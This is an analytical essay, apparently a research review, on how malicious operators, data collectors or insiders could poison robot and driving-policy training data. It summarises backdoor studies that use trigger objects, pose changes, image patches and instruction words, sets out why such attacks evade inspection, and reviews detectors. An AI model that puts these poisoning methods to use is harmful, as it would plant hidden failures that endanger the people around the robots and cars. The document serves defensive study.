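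Waymo called the man a disgruntled former vehicle operator. Engadget's *Ex-Waymo driver arrested* reports that he had worked through a staffing agency, Genesis10. Waymo had ended his assignment nearly a year before the crash because he failed to meet its safety standards. AP cites court documents that link his car to several earlier offences against Waymo vehicles between October and December 2019, which caused more than $3,200 in damage.

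The case is good evidence that someone who has held this job may carry a grudge for months and act on it repeatedly. It is much weaker evidence of poisoning, because he no longer had access to Waymo's controls, a person was driving the van manually, and nobody alleged that he had tampered with training data. His dismissal implies that someone at Waymo or the agency had assessed his work. Neither AP nor Engadget reports whether Waymo had trained on his recordings or whether it looked at them again after his arrest.

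The crash also suggests how someone outside the vehicle could influence the data. The driver of the second Waymo vehicle told police that the man had made him brake five times and swerve. If that vehicle had been driving itself, each of those reactions could have been a takeover by an honest, competent operator. The operator's correction would be right for a situation that an attacker had staged. Someone who did this often enough, always in the same model of car, might teach a policy to brake unnecessarily around that model. Checking the operator's record would not expose the attack, because the operator would have responded correctly.

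Many people might be willing to attempt malicious interventions. AP cites an Arizona Republic report that police in Chandler, Arizona, had documented at least 21 cases involving Waymo vehicles in two years. A man waved a gun at one van, and a Jeep forced vans off the road six times. Those people presumably wanted to frighten or obstruct the vehicles, and nothing suggests that they were thinking about what the software would learn.

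### Remote operators and paid recorders

When a robot gets stuck in a kitchen or warehouse, the person who frees it may be far away. According to *The human work behind humanoid robots is being hidden*, a summary of a February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, the humanoid robot makers Figure and 1X plan to collect large amounts of real-world data or to have remote operators guide robots through difficult tasks.

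A remote operator who helps a robot does not necessarily train it, because a company could discard the recordings. Physical Intelligence and *Meituan-Robotics-0* do train on corrections, but the summary of the MIT Technology Review article doesn't establish whether Figure or 1X does.

When the corrections are used for training, a remote operator may have more influence than a safety driver. In a fleet like the one Yu and colleagues built, an operator's bad habit could spread to other robots before the training run ends. The company would also have to make sure that the person at the controls is the one who logged in, which is harder when the operator is in another city than when they are in the driver's seat of a test car.

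Many more people record demonstrations. They seldom interrupt a running policy, so most of them could not make a malicious intervention in the strict sense. But engineers often mix demonstrations and interventions in one training set, and a false demonstration can do similar harm.

China has built centres dedicated to this work. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), citing the news site Rest of World, reports more than 40 state-funded centres, about two dozen of them fully operational. Workers wear virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons and repeat small tasks, such as opening a microwave door, hundreds of times. One of the largest centres, in Beijing, covers more than 10,000 square metres and teaches robots 16 tasks, including assembly-line work and elderly care. Hou's *DO ANDROIDS DREAM OF DOMESTIC FEATS?* (2026) describes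 a Beijing centre with nearly 200 human trainers and 100 robots.

If 200 trainers divided 16 tasks evenly, 12 or 13 would teach each task, and each trainer would supply about 8% of that task's recordings. In The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, the general manager of one centre says that even a basic skill requires thousands of sets of data. If a task required 5,000 recordings, for example, one trainer would make about 400. A supervisor on the same floor could watch some of them being made, but hardly all.

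Other people record at home or in their ordinary jobs. Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, has hired thousands of contractors in more than 50 countries to film their chores with iPhones strapped to their heads, according to Developments Today's *Humanoid robotics has found a new kind of gig work*, which summarises another MIT Technology Review report. Micro1 sells the footage to robotics firms. There may be several contracts between the firm that trains on a clip and the person who filmed it, so if a clip looks suspicious, the firm may not know who made it.

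The robot itself may also come to the home. Rest of World followed a customer in Beijing who paid 149 yuan, about $22, for a three-hour visit from a robot made by X Square Robot. The robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, while a human housekeeper who came with it did most of the chores. The robot was there mainly to collect training data from a real household.

A worker recording robot training data in a room can plant a backdoor more easily than a driver can, because the worker controls when the trigger appears. The worker can put a red cup in view, perform the wrong movement, then take the cup away and perform the right one. A driver has to wait for the trigger, such as a lorry with a certain logo, to appear on the road. Even a customer who lets the robot in controls what it sees, though not what its operators do.

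Some of these workers have reason to be resentful. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) describes thousands of factory workers who wear cameras that record their movements for companies developing factory robots. Many fear surveillance and losing their jobs. DW doesn't report that any of them spoiled a recording, and most people who dislike their work don't sabotage it. One of the Chinese trainers called the job fine but a bit boring, and boredom seems more likely to make someone fold carelessly than plant a backdoor.

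Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, warn that malicious data collectors could poison training data and that bad incentives could lead collectors to favour volume over quality. In a centre that rewards volume, rushed work produces many poor recordings, and a few deliberately wrong ones may be mistaken for careless work.

### Insiders

Drivers and recorders have to get their data past the company's filters, but an employee who can edit the logs may be able to bypass those filters. Under the Sirius weights calculated earlier, an intervention counted nearly 24 times as much as one of the policy's own actions. An insider could therefore give a harmful robot action far more influence by changing its label from "robot" to "intervention", without altering the video. An insider who can only approve data could carry out a less noticeable attack by letting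 an accomplice's recordings through.

The nearest public case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later confirmed that he had "maliciously interfered" with model training. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said he had interfered with a research project of its commercial technology team, and that its formal commercial projects and large models were not affected. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

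Social media posts made larger claims, describing damage of up to $10 million. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) states that figure as fact. According to the article, ByteDance called the reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars, and of 8,000 affected processors, "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage to its reputation, but as a plaintiff it also had reason to show that it had been harmed.

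If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee with an ordinary workplace complaint was able to disrupt training for weeks, which makes the insider in the table realistic. The alleged method was different from poisoning, though. Tampering with code can make training fail, which engineers will eventually notice, whereas a poisoner wants training to produce a model that appears to work normally. The case also involved no robots, vehicles or human corrections.

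### The public record

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a malicious intervention on a robot or vehicle. The Waymo case involved a former operator with a grudge, but no attack on the learner. The alleged attack on training in the ByteDance case did not involve an operator. Sinha and colleagues name malicious data collectors as a risk but report no incident.

The lack of known attacks is only limited reassurance, because such attacks would be hard to recognise. The first sign would be a car braking oddly at one junction after an update. Engineers might blame a gap in the training data and collect more examples, which could fix the fault without revealing its cause. Even if the company traced the fault to one driver, it would have trouble proving intent and little to gain from publicising the discovery.

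Another, simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that poisoning a fleet through takeovers takes patience and some knowledge of how the company trains its models, whereas the man in Tempe needed only his own car and its brakes. The attacker may also never find out whether the poisoning worked.

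## What do experiments with poisoned demonstrations show?

No attack on a fleet has been documented, so the best evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers have poisoned the training data of grid-world agents, simulated racing cars and real robot arms. None of these experiments used takeovers of a running policy. The attackers usually tamper with whole demonstrations, and some edit the recordings in ways that nobody could achieve with a joystick. A result applies more directly to a malicious operator if the operator could have produced the same data with the controls.

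### A demonstrator who performs badly on purpose

The attacker most like a bad-faith operator appears in Alipanah's (2025) master's thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*. Alipanah imagines a demonstrator who carries out a whole task in a small simulated world, scoring as badly as possible while still resembling an expert. Nobody edits the recordings, and each run obeys the simulation's rules, so a person at a keyboard could in principle have performed it.

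The learner in the thesis uses inverse reinforcement learning rather than copying actions. It infers the demonstrator's goal from the demonstrations, expresses that goal as a reward, and trains a new policy to maximize that reward. A false reward could therefore change the policy's behaviour even in places that no malicious demonstration visited.

Alipanah tested a common version called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It summarises the demonstrations by their features, such as how often they pass through a dangerous square, and looks for a reward that would lead a policy to produce the same average features. The attacker's problem is to

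minimise the true reward of the malicious demonstrations, subject to ‖μ(malicious) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

where μ stands for the average features and ε limits how far the malicious demonstrations may differ from the expert's. The true reward is the one the expert really pursues, which the learner never sees. If the learner matches the average features exactly, then

learner's true reward = (1 − δ) × expert's reward + δ × malicious demonstrator's reward

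where δ is the malicious share of the data.

*Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, a conference poster by Alipanah and Pant (2025), tests malicious demonstrations on two tasks. One of them, CliffWorld, is a ten-step walk beside a cliff. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and stepping onto the cliff subtracts 10. Each dataset held 1,000 demonstrations. When 10% of them were malicious, the learned policy lost about 10 points, roughly the same as when 50% came from a demonstrator who acted at random under the same similarity limit. Each malicious demonstration did about five times as much harm as a random one.

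The damage depends heavily on the similarity limit. By the formula above, poisoning 10% of the data can lower the policy's reward by 10 points only if the malicious demonstrations earn about 100 points less than the expert's. A demonstrator would have to spend most of the ten-step run on the cliff to do that badly, and anyone who watched the recording would notice. Under the tightest limit in the thesis's plots, a policy trained only on malicious demonstrations still earned roughly half its normal reward, so a 10% share would have lowered the reward by about one point. Alipanah and Pant also report that the damage shrinks when the attacker has to mimic the expert closely.

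Poisoning did less damage in the other task, Four Rooms, where the agent has 50 steps to find its way through narrow doorways and the one hazardous square carries a penalty of only 3 points. Malicious demonstrations still did more harm than random ones, but the gap was smaller and performance fell more gradually. Alipanah suggests that a few bad moves matter less in a long run, and that a larger world makes it harder to find misleading behaviour that also looks normal. The two tasks differ in size, length and penalties, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Driving resembles both tasks, since small errors do little harm for most of a long journey but can be serious in a few places.

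Alipanah also tried to detect the malicious demonstrations. He trained a neural network to compress each run into a short list of numbers, then plotted those numbers to see whether expert and malicious runs formed separate groups. The groups separated clearly in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld, where the attack did more damage. Some attackers in the Four Rooms plots were easier to pick out because their similarity limits were looser, by up to ten times, than any in the attack experiments. Alipanah calls these findings preliminary and gives no detection rate.

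The attacker knows the true reward, the rules of the world and the expert's behaviour, and uses a computer to work out the most harmful plan. A malicious driver would lack these advantages and have to rely on intuition. But the driver would also have an easier goal if the target were a single junction, because the attack wouldn't need to lower the car's average performance.

### A cue in the workspace

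Most experiments on robot arms involve backdoors, where the poisoned behaviour appears only when a trigger is present. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, trained two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on recorded human teleoperation to sort screws by colour and pack parts. The trigger was an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the scene. The researchers altered five episodes, 10% of the data, so that the arm did the wrong thing when the object was present, such as dropping a screw while lifting it.

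Each arm then attempted each task ten times with the object and ten times without it:

| Task and arm | Correct runs without the object | Attacker's behaviour with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting, FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Colour sorting, xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Packing, FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Packing, xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The study also doesn't report how often an unpoisoned policy drops a screw when it sees the same object. Still, 36 successful attacks in 40 attempts are unlikely to be due to chance.

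Zhang and colleagues altered the movements after recording them, but an operator could have produced very similar data by putting the object on the bench and letting go of the screw at the same moment, five times in an afternoon. The altered movements had to stay within the arm's limits on speed and force, which an operator's movements would do automatically.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it carry out a different task. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In the poisoned demonstrations, which made up 1% of the training data, the robot ignored its instruction, picked up the trigger object and put it on a plate.

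Huang and her co-authors compared their own attack with earlier ones, including GoBA, which mixes poisoned demonstrations with clean ones and trains as usual. An operator who can only contribute data could do roughly the same. GoBA's trigger object made the robot fail its instructed task in an average of about 80% of runs across four models on simulated tasks. Clean models failed in about 13% of runs with the object in view. But with GoBA, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 13% of runs. It nearly always reached towards the trigger object, then failed at a later stage, such as releasing it.

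The paper's own method raised completion of the attacker's task to 78%, but it requires control of the training process and a trigger object designed by computer. An insider might be able to arrange both, but a driver or teleoperator could not. With this method, adding two poisoned demonstrations to 200 clean ones for each of four tasks was enough to redirect a real robot arm. When a blue cup was present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, nearly the same as the 50 completed by a policy trained only on clean demonstrations.

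The result for simple mixing is the better guide to what a malicious operator could achieve, and it is worrying. A saboteur who only wants a car to malfunction behind a certain lorry doesn't need it to complete a complicated manoeuvre. Making the car take a particular detour is harder, at least with 1% of the data poisoned. Huang and colleagues found that poisoning a larger share makes the earlier attacks more effective but often worsens normal performance, which might give the attacker away.

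A robot's starting position can also be a trigger. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a slight change in the arm's initial pose. They imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician with a legitimate reason to set the joints before a task. They poisoned 10% of the 100 real recordings for each of five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg.

Over 100 trials per task, the arm failed in roughly 90% to 98% of runs that began in the altered pose, across five types of model. Without this trigger, success usually fell by only a few percentage points. On the peg task, for example, one model succeeded in 93.2% of trials after clean training and 91.0% after poisoned training.

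Guo and colleagues count the attack as successful when the robot fails its task, but they don't report how often a clean model fails when it starts in the altered pose. Although a small change in pose is unlikely to explain failure rates above 90% on its own, the measure can mislead. On the longest simulated tasks, one poisoned model succeeded in 48.3% of ordinary runs, so it failed in 51.7%. Its attack success rate was 45.7%, which by the paper's definition means that it failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it.

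A program computed the bad movements from good ones, so nobody performed them. When random movements were used instead, attack success with one model dropped from about 90% to between 68% and 76%, and normal performance also fell. The policy learned the bad behavior better when the bad examples resembled one another. A saboteur who makes the same wrong movement each time may therefore do more harm than one who moves the joystick at random.

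A technician could set the starting pose, and a teleoperator could perform consistently wrong movements from it. A person who takes over halfway through a task has less control over the starting pose, because the policy has already moved the arm.

Later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove these backdoors. In the screw-sorting task, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned policy on small amounts of extra clean data, and the attack still worked in three or four of five trials. Huang and colleagues trained for 5,000 more steps on clean demonstrations, which lowered completion of the attacker's task from 86.4% to 73.4% in one simulated setting. Normal performance also fell by five points, so part of that drop may have come from the robot getting worse at tasks in general.

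Defenders can also watch for a backdoor while the robot works. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns the normal patterns inside a policy from trusted runs and raises an alarm when they change. After training on three simulated tasks, the detector was tested on unfamiliar ones. It caught 83% of the runs in which a physical object triggered GoBA, with false alarms in about 9% of normal runs. For an attack that relabels selected actions, it caught 74% with no false alarms. On a real robot arm, it caught every triggered run with no false alarms.

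*TMT* also describes a repair that retrains the poisoned policy to act the same with and without the trigger. After the repair, success on the original task with the trigger present rose to 92–96%. The retraining uses matching scenes with and without the trigger, so engineers first have to identify the trigger.

### Edited recordings

An attacker can plant a backdoor without making any of the demonstrated actions wrong. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) altered only the images in demonstrations of a simulated car race, driven by a program trained with reinforcement learning. They added a small coloured patch to 5% of the frames in which the program accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, and then trained a new policy by behaviour cloning.

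That policy learned to accelerate when the patch appeared. In one set of runs, it selected acceleration on 96.45% of frames with the patch, compared with 30.80% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, its average reward was 838.99, against 841.28 for the clean policy, so an engineer who tested only normal driving would have almost no reason to suspect a problem.

The patch's harm depended on when it appeared. Kalra and colleagues limited themselves to 100 uses per race. When they chose the moments at random, the average reward fell from about 833 to 795. They then used the patch only when the policy very strongly favored an action other than accelerating, such as turning in a sharp bend. The average reward fell to about −4,700, because a patch that is harmless on a straight road can send a car off the track at a corner.

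A human driver can't add pixels to a recording, so to get the same effect, the driver would have to make a real cue appear in front of the cameras mostly at moments when accelerating was correct. That would be difficult on a public road, but also unusually hard to catch. The driver would have done nothing wrong, so any check that compares an operator's actions with good driving would find no errors.

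Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, went after the written instruction instead. They trained smolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 clean episodes of 15 seconds each. They then added one or three false episodes whose instructions contained an invented trigger word, paired with a command to hold one fixed position. The rates below come from 30 real trials without the word and 90 with it for each model:

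| False episodes added | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Three false episodes, less than 1% of the data, made the robot fail every time the word appeared. But the fall from 50% to 0% overstates the effect of the poisoning. The clean model had never seen the word, and the word alone cut its success rate almost in half, to 27.8% (top row). The poisoning accounts for the fall from 27.8% to 0%, which is still a large effect for 45 seconds of data. Most other studies of triggers on real robots lack this comparison and could overstate the effect of poisoning in the same way.

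The number of false episodes also changed how the robot failed. With one in its training data, the robot missed the brick or the square, though its movements stayed about as close to the human recordings as before. With three, it locked into the fixed position. A check for strange movements would probably catch the second failure but might miss the first.

A teleoperator could perform a version of this attack by moving the arm to one position and holding it there. The recording would show the arm moving into position, unlike Bühler and Schutera's false episodes, which repeated a single still image. The operator would also need to control the text of the instruction, which some data-collection workers might write but a driver who takes over a car does not.

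It also remains open whether an attacker needs a fixed number of false examples or a fixed share of the data, and an experiment with 320 episodes can't settle this. Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which 250 poisoned samples were enough for models of very different sizes. They calculate that 1% of a shared collection of about 22,900 robot episodes would be roughly 230. Collecting more honest data gives a company little protection if a fixed number is enough, but large fleets are much safer from a single operator if the share matters.

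### A supplier of safe-looking data

The attacker in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026), who is the furthest removed from a person at the controls, sells recordings that are safe to copy. The paper argues that demonstrations of openly dangerous behaviour are "trivial to detect via inspection", and it includes the poisoned recordings in *State Backdoor* in this criticism. The slight change of pose in those recordings may be hard to notice when the robot is at work, but a reviewer of the training data would see an arm moving the wrong way.

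In one attack, the dangerous behavior appears in videos generated from the poisoned recordings rather than in the recordings themselves. Some robotics teams create additional training data from real recordings using a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop. The attacker changes the video frames in ways that people can't easily see but that alter what the world model generates. The original recording might show a robot putting a toy train into a gift box, while the generated video shows it putting in a bomb.

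When the attack was tested with an unfamiliar camera angle and a vague instruction, the world model generated the dangerous action in 5% to 100% of attempts, depending on the object. With a familiar angle and a specific instruction, the rate was zero for six of the nine objects and at most 25% for the others. Without an attack, the rate was almost always zero. Rathbun and colleagues did not train a robot on the generated videos, because they sometimes showed objects appearing from nowhere or the arm gripping them in impossible ways.

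They did complete an attack on a different kind of world model, one that predicts the result of each action and can replace a simulator in reinforcement learning. They altered 5% of the starting scenes in a simple simulated navigation task. The trained agent moved towards a corner whenever it saw the trigger and performed normally without it.

A driver or teleoperator can't make these changes to a video. The attacker also needs access to the inner workings of the world model, though many teams use public models. An operator could still choose unusual objects and camera angles, which made the attack more effective in these tests.

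A reviewer would notice a robot putting a gun or a bomb in a gift box, but could easily miss a car that brakes half a second late, especially among thousands of recordings. Inspection is therefore less likely to catch poisoned recordings of everyday driving, since a malicious operator doesn't need to make them look dangerous.

### From demonstrations to takeovers

The attackers in these experiments have very different powers:

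| Study | What the attacker can do | Amount poisoned | Could an operator produce the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alipanah | Perform whole demonstrations with full knowledge of the task | 10% in the main comparison | Yes, though without the computed plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | Add an object and alter recorded movements | 10%, or 5 episodes | Yes, by making the wrong movement deliberately |
| Huang and colleagues | Supply demonstrations, design the trigger and control training | 1% | The demonstrations, but not the training |
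| Guo and colleagues | Alter recordings and later set the arm's pose | 10% | Similar data, if the operator sets the starting pose |
| Kalra and colleagues | Edit images but not actions | 2.31% | Only by controlling when a real cue appears |
| Bühler and Schutera | Add false recordings and edit instructions | 1 or 3 episodes added to 320 | Similar data, if the operator writes the instructions |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Make subtle edits to video using knowledge of the world model | 5% of starting scenes in the complete attack | No |

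Several findings should carry over to takeovers, because systems that copy corrections are trained in much the same way as the robot arms above. A policy that performs well in ordinary tests can still contain a backdoor. When the dataset is small, a single operator could also supply enough poisoned data to create one.

In the earlier example, Sirius gave corrections tenfold weight. At that weight, false corrections making up 1% of the samples would match the 10% share of poisoned data in the experiments with the industrial arms and the starting pose. The comparison is approximate because a policy learns less from one false example counted ten times than from ten varied examples.

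Other features of live takeovers could make the attack harder. The operator may have only a few seconds to act while the trigger is in view. A false correction also starts from a situation the policy helped create, so it may change the policy's behavior in fewer situations than a full demonstration would.

Honest operators could also undo some of the damage if human-gated training is repeated in rounds, as in the work of Kelly and colleagues. If a poisoned car began braking behind lorries with a certain logo, honest drivers who met those lorries would take over and supply counterexamples for the next round. The experiments above train on a fixed dataset, so they leave no chance for such corrections. The protection would be weak if the trigger were rare, and an attacker who controls the trigger could hide it until needed.

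*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats who intervenes, when they intervene and how much weight each sample gets as separate design decisions. The poisoning experiments varied none of these, and they did not test the false signals that arise when training penalises the policy's actions before a correction, ranks the correction above those actions, or treats the absence of an intervention as approval. The experiments also divide the data into clean and poisoned parts, whereas a real fleet would mix data from many operators with different habits and skill levels.

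Researchers could close much of this gap without a fleet. They could have several people take turns supervising one robot arm, and secretly instruct one of them to teach it a particular fault through takeovers. They could then train the same system with and without that person's takeovers to measure the damage, and repeat the test over several rounds to see whether the other supervisors corrected it.

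## How much do honest interventions vary?

Honest operators take over at different moments, for different reasons and with different levels of skill. Many of their corrections also make things worse, at least for a while. To pick out a saboteur from honest operators, a company needs to know how much normal behaviour varies.

### Rescues that look like mistakes

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Each clip lasts 20 seconds, and the assistance switches off in the middle. About two thirds of the clips come from cars running the manufacturer's own system, and the rest come from cars running openpilot, an add-on system.

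Most of these takeovers give little evidence of whether the car was driving badly. Drivers took over to make a turn in 4,192 clips, to stop for a traffic light or sign in 3,090, and to change lanes in 2,581. These planned manoeuvres make up 60% of the collection. Reviewers removed them and the unclear cases, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

Sorting the clips was difficult even with video. When the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.53. The reviewers only had to identify the type of manoeuvre, which is easier than judging a driver's motive.

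To measure danger, Wang and Zhou use time-to-collision, or TTC. This is how long it would take the car to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their current speeds:

TTC = gap / closing speed

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 3 seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the lowest TTC in the five seconds after the switch-off was below the lowest in the five seconds before it.

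It would be easy to conclude that the drivers made things worse, but much of the effect is arithmetic. While a car closes at a steady speed, its TTC falls by one second every second, whoever is in control. The TTC starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, at a rate greater than

(closing speed)² / gap

In the example, that is 3.3 m/s², which is firm braking. Suppose the driver takes over at that moment but needs a second to start braking hard, while the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. The gap shrinks to 20 metres and the TTC falls to 2 seconds. The driver then brakes at 6 m/s². A second later, the gap is 13 metres, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the TTC has risen to 3.25 seconds. The driver has prevented a crash, but the lowest TTC in the log is 3 seconds under automation and 2 seconds under human control.

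The recordings fit this explanation. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average TTC reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three quarters of the 2,031 closing conflicts ended within five seconds. If the TTC was already at its lowest when the driver took over, a further fall of a tenth of a second in duration would have put the case among the 78.5%.

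Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the recordings can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. A saboteur could take over from a car that was about to brake, wait a second and then brake hard. The TTC would fall, reach its lowest point just after the takeover and recover, much as it does in an honest rescue.

An honest driver may also seem to brake for no reason. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible on video but missing from the recorded sensor signals, appeared in them late, or didn't match them. An automatic check that used only the signals might reject some of these corrections, which could be among the most useful in the collection.

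### The same failure, different moments

Some of the variation in ADAS-TO comes from differences in the traffic drivers faced. GAINS (Zhang et al.) removed that source of variation by showing people the same events repeatedly. It used 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 kinds of task. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have intervened.

For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames (0.7 to 1.7 seconds) and 13% by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds). If two operators react a second apart, neither is necessarily behaving oddly, because one person's timing can vary that much between viewings.

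Differences of this size can change what a robot learns, because Sirius and RLIF both use the moment of takeover to identify bad actions. If an operator reacts three seconds later than last time, each method will treat different actions as bad after the same failure. A saboteur who shifts a takeover by a second or two to make a good action look bad would stay within the range of an honest but inconsistent operator.

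The study had only two operators, and marking a video is easier than taking hold of a moving robot. By the fifth viewing, the operators also knew what was coming, which may have changed when they reacted.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 people who watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a place on the map for the robot to drive to. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot time to free itself.

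The researchers then continued the simulation from each intervention to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore. Novices did not significantly improve on the robot working alone, and some made it do worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help from anyone. The novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, though the comparison is rough because there were only five experts. Someone who often intervenes too early, does some harm and seems confident may just be new to the job.

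By the study's measure, the choice of tunnel affected timing about three times as much as expertise did. If a company compares two operators who work in different places, any difference in their timing may therefore be due more to the places than to the operators.

Honest operators also differ in how often they take over. *I3L* (2026) describes three operators with different levels of experience, who each trained a robot arm to hang up mugs. At first they intervened for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. A manager looking for suspicious behaviour might have started with the second operator, whose share was more than double the others'. After three rounds of training, the cumulative shares had fallen to 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%.

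If a company instead checked whether each correction helped, honest operators would often fail that test too. In the *Q-OIL* experiments, 30.1% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from finishing the task than it was when the person took over. People also tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, even if its latest action was reasonable. Sometimes they used a different but equally valid approach, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right.

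Corrections can be much more uniform when the task is narrow. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm as it stacked trays, stacked cups or inserted a marker. The joints could move in seven independent directions, but two or three directions accounted for at least 96% of the corrections' total squared size. These directions hardly changed when the researchers left out any one recording.

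In a task like that, an unusual movement would stand out. The method would be less useful against a saboteur who moved the arm backwards along the usual line, for example by pulling the marker away from its hole. This kind of analysis treats a direction and its opposite as the same, so the false correction would fit the pattern.

### Taste and necessity

Some takeovers are necessary, such as braking for a red light that the car can't recognise, while others only reflect the driver's preferences. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked 17 people recruited within Porsche to commute for a week in cars that controlled their own speed but not their steering. After each intervention, the driver recorded the reason as a voice message, which gave more detail than Tesla gets from its four feedback categories.

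The drivers intervened once every 1.7 minutes on average, for a total of 3,335 interventions. With each driver given equal weight, the reasons were:

| Reason for intervening | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic that the system wasn't designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong map or sensor information | 12.3% |
| Accident | 2.3% |
| Other or unknown | 3.7% |

Some of these preferences were illegal. In roughly a fifth of all interventions, the driver took the car over the speed limit on a straight road. Fifteen of the 17 drivers set the system's speed above the limit at least once, so a company that treated lawbreaking as a sign of malice would suspect almost all of them.

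Preferences also differed between drivers. Six drivers made more than 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower speed limit. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), drivers' responses varied more when the takeover was optional than when it was required. Malicious takeovers would probably be easiest to hide among optional ones, because honest drivers agree least about those.

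In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) studied drivers' taste separately from their need to intervene. They had 43 regular users of driver assistance drive a 4.5-kilometre country road in a simulator. The system could handle everything on the route, so nobody had to take over.

Each person first drove with the ordinary system, twice with interventions allowed and once without. They then did the same with an adaptive system, which had learned from their second drive and updated itself after each new one. When a driver used the pedals, the adaptive system extended the change in speed back in time by up to three seconds, because people react late. It then averaged the result with the car's planned speed, because people also overreact.

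An intervention was in effect for 54.68% of the driving time with the ordinary system and 22.97% with the adaptive system. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 drivers rated the adaptive system's choice of speeds higher. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The adaptive system also saved drivers' speed settings, which they had to re-enter on every drive with the ordinary one.

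The experiment is good evidence that voluntary interventions contain usable information about what a driver likes. It is weaker evidence that such a system can identify which interventions to learn from, because this one learned from all of them, including accidental ones. The affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo what the car had learned.

The averaging would only slightly delay the effect of a malicious driver's corrections. Suppose the car plans to drive at 80 km/h and the driver keeps forcing it down to 40. Ignoring the other adjustments, the planned speed would be 60 km/h after one round, 50 after two and 45 after three. The change would stay in that person's car unless the manufacturer pooled such changes across its fleet.

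Schwager and colleagues also cite earlier research in which drivers intervened consistently at particular places but not at similar ones. The imaginary commuter who took over at the same bend 460 times a year would show the same pattern. Repeated interventions at one spot are therefore poor evidence of malice on their own.

### One malicious operator in a thousand

Investigators could also look for sabotage by flagging takeovers that the situation doesn't seem to explain. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict ordinary takeovers from road video, cabin video and vehicle signals in recordings from 150 drivers. Each model was scored by its average precision, roughly the share of its alarms that are correct.

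When the models had data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, the best score was 0.514, compared with 0.120 for guessing. The researchers then withheld that data and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted. The scores fell to between 0.056 and 0.070, compared with 0.035 for guessing. With one false alarm allowed per hour of driving, the models predicted at most 2% of takeovers. A company that treated unpredictable takeovers as suspicious would therefore suspect nearly all of them.

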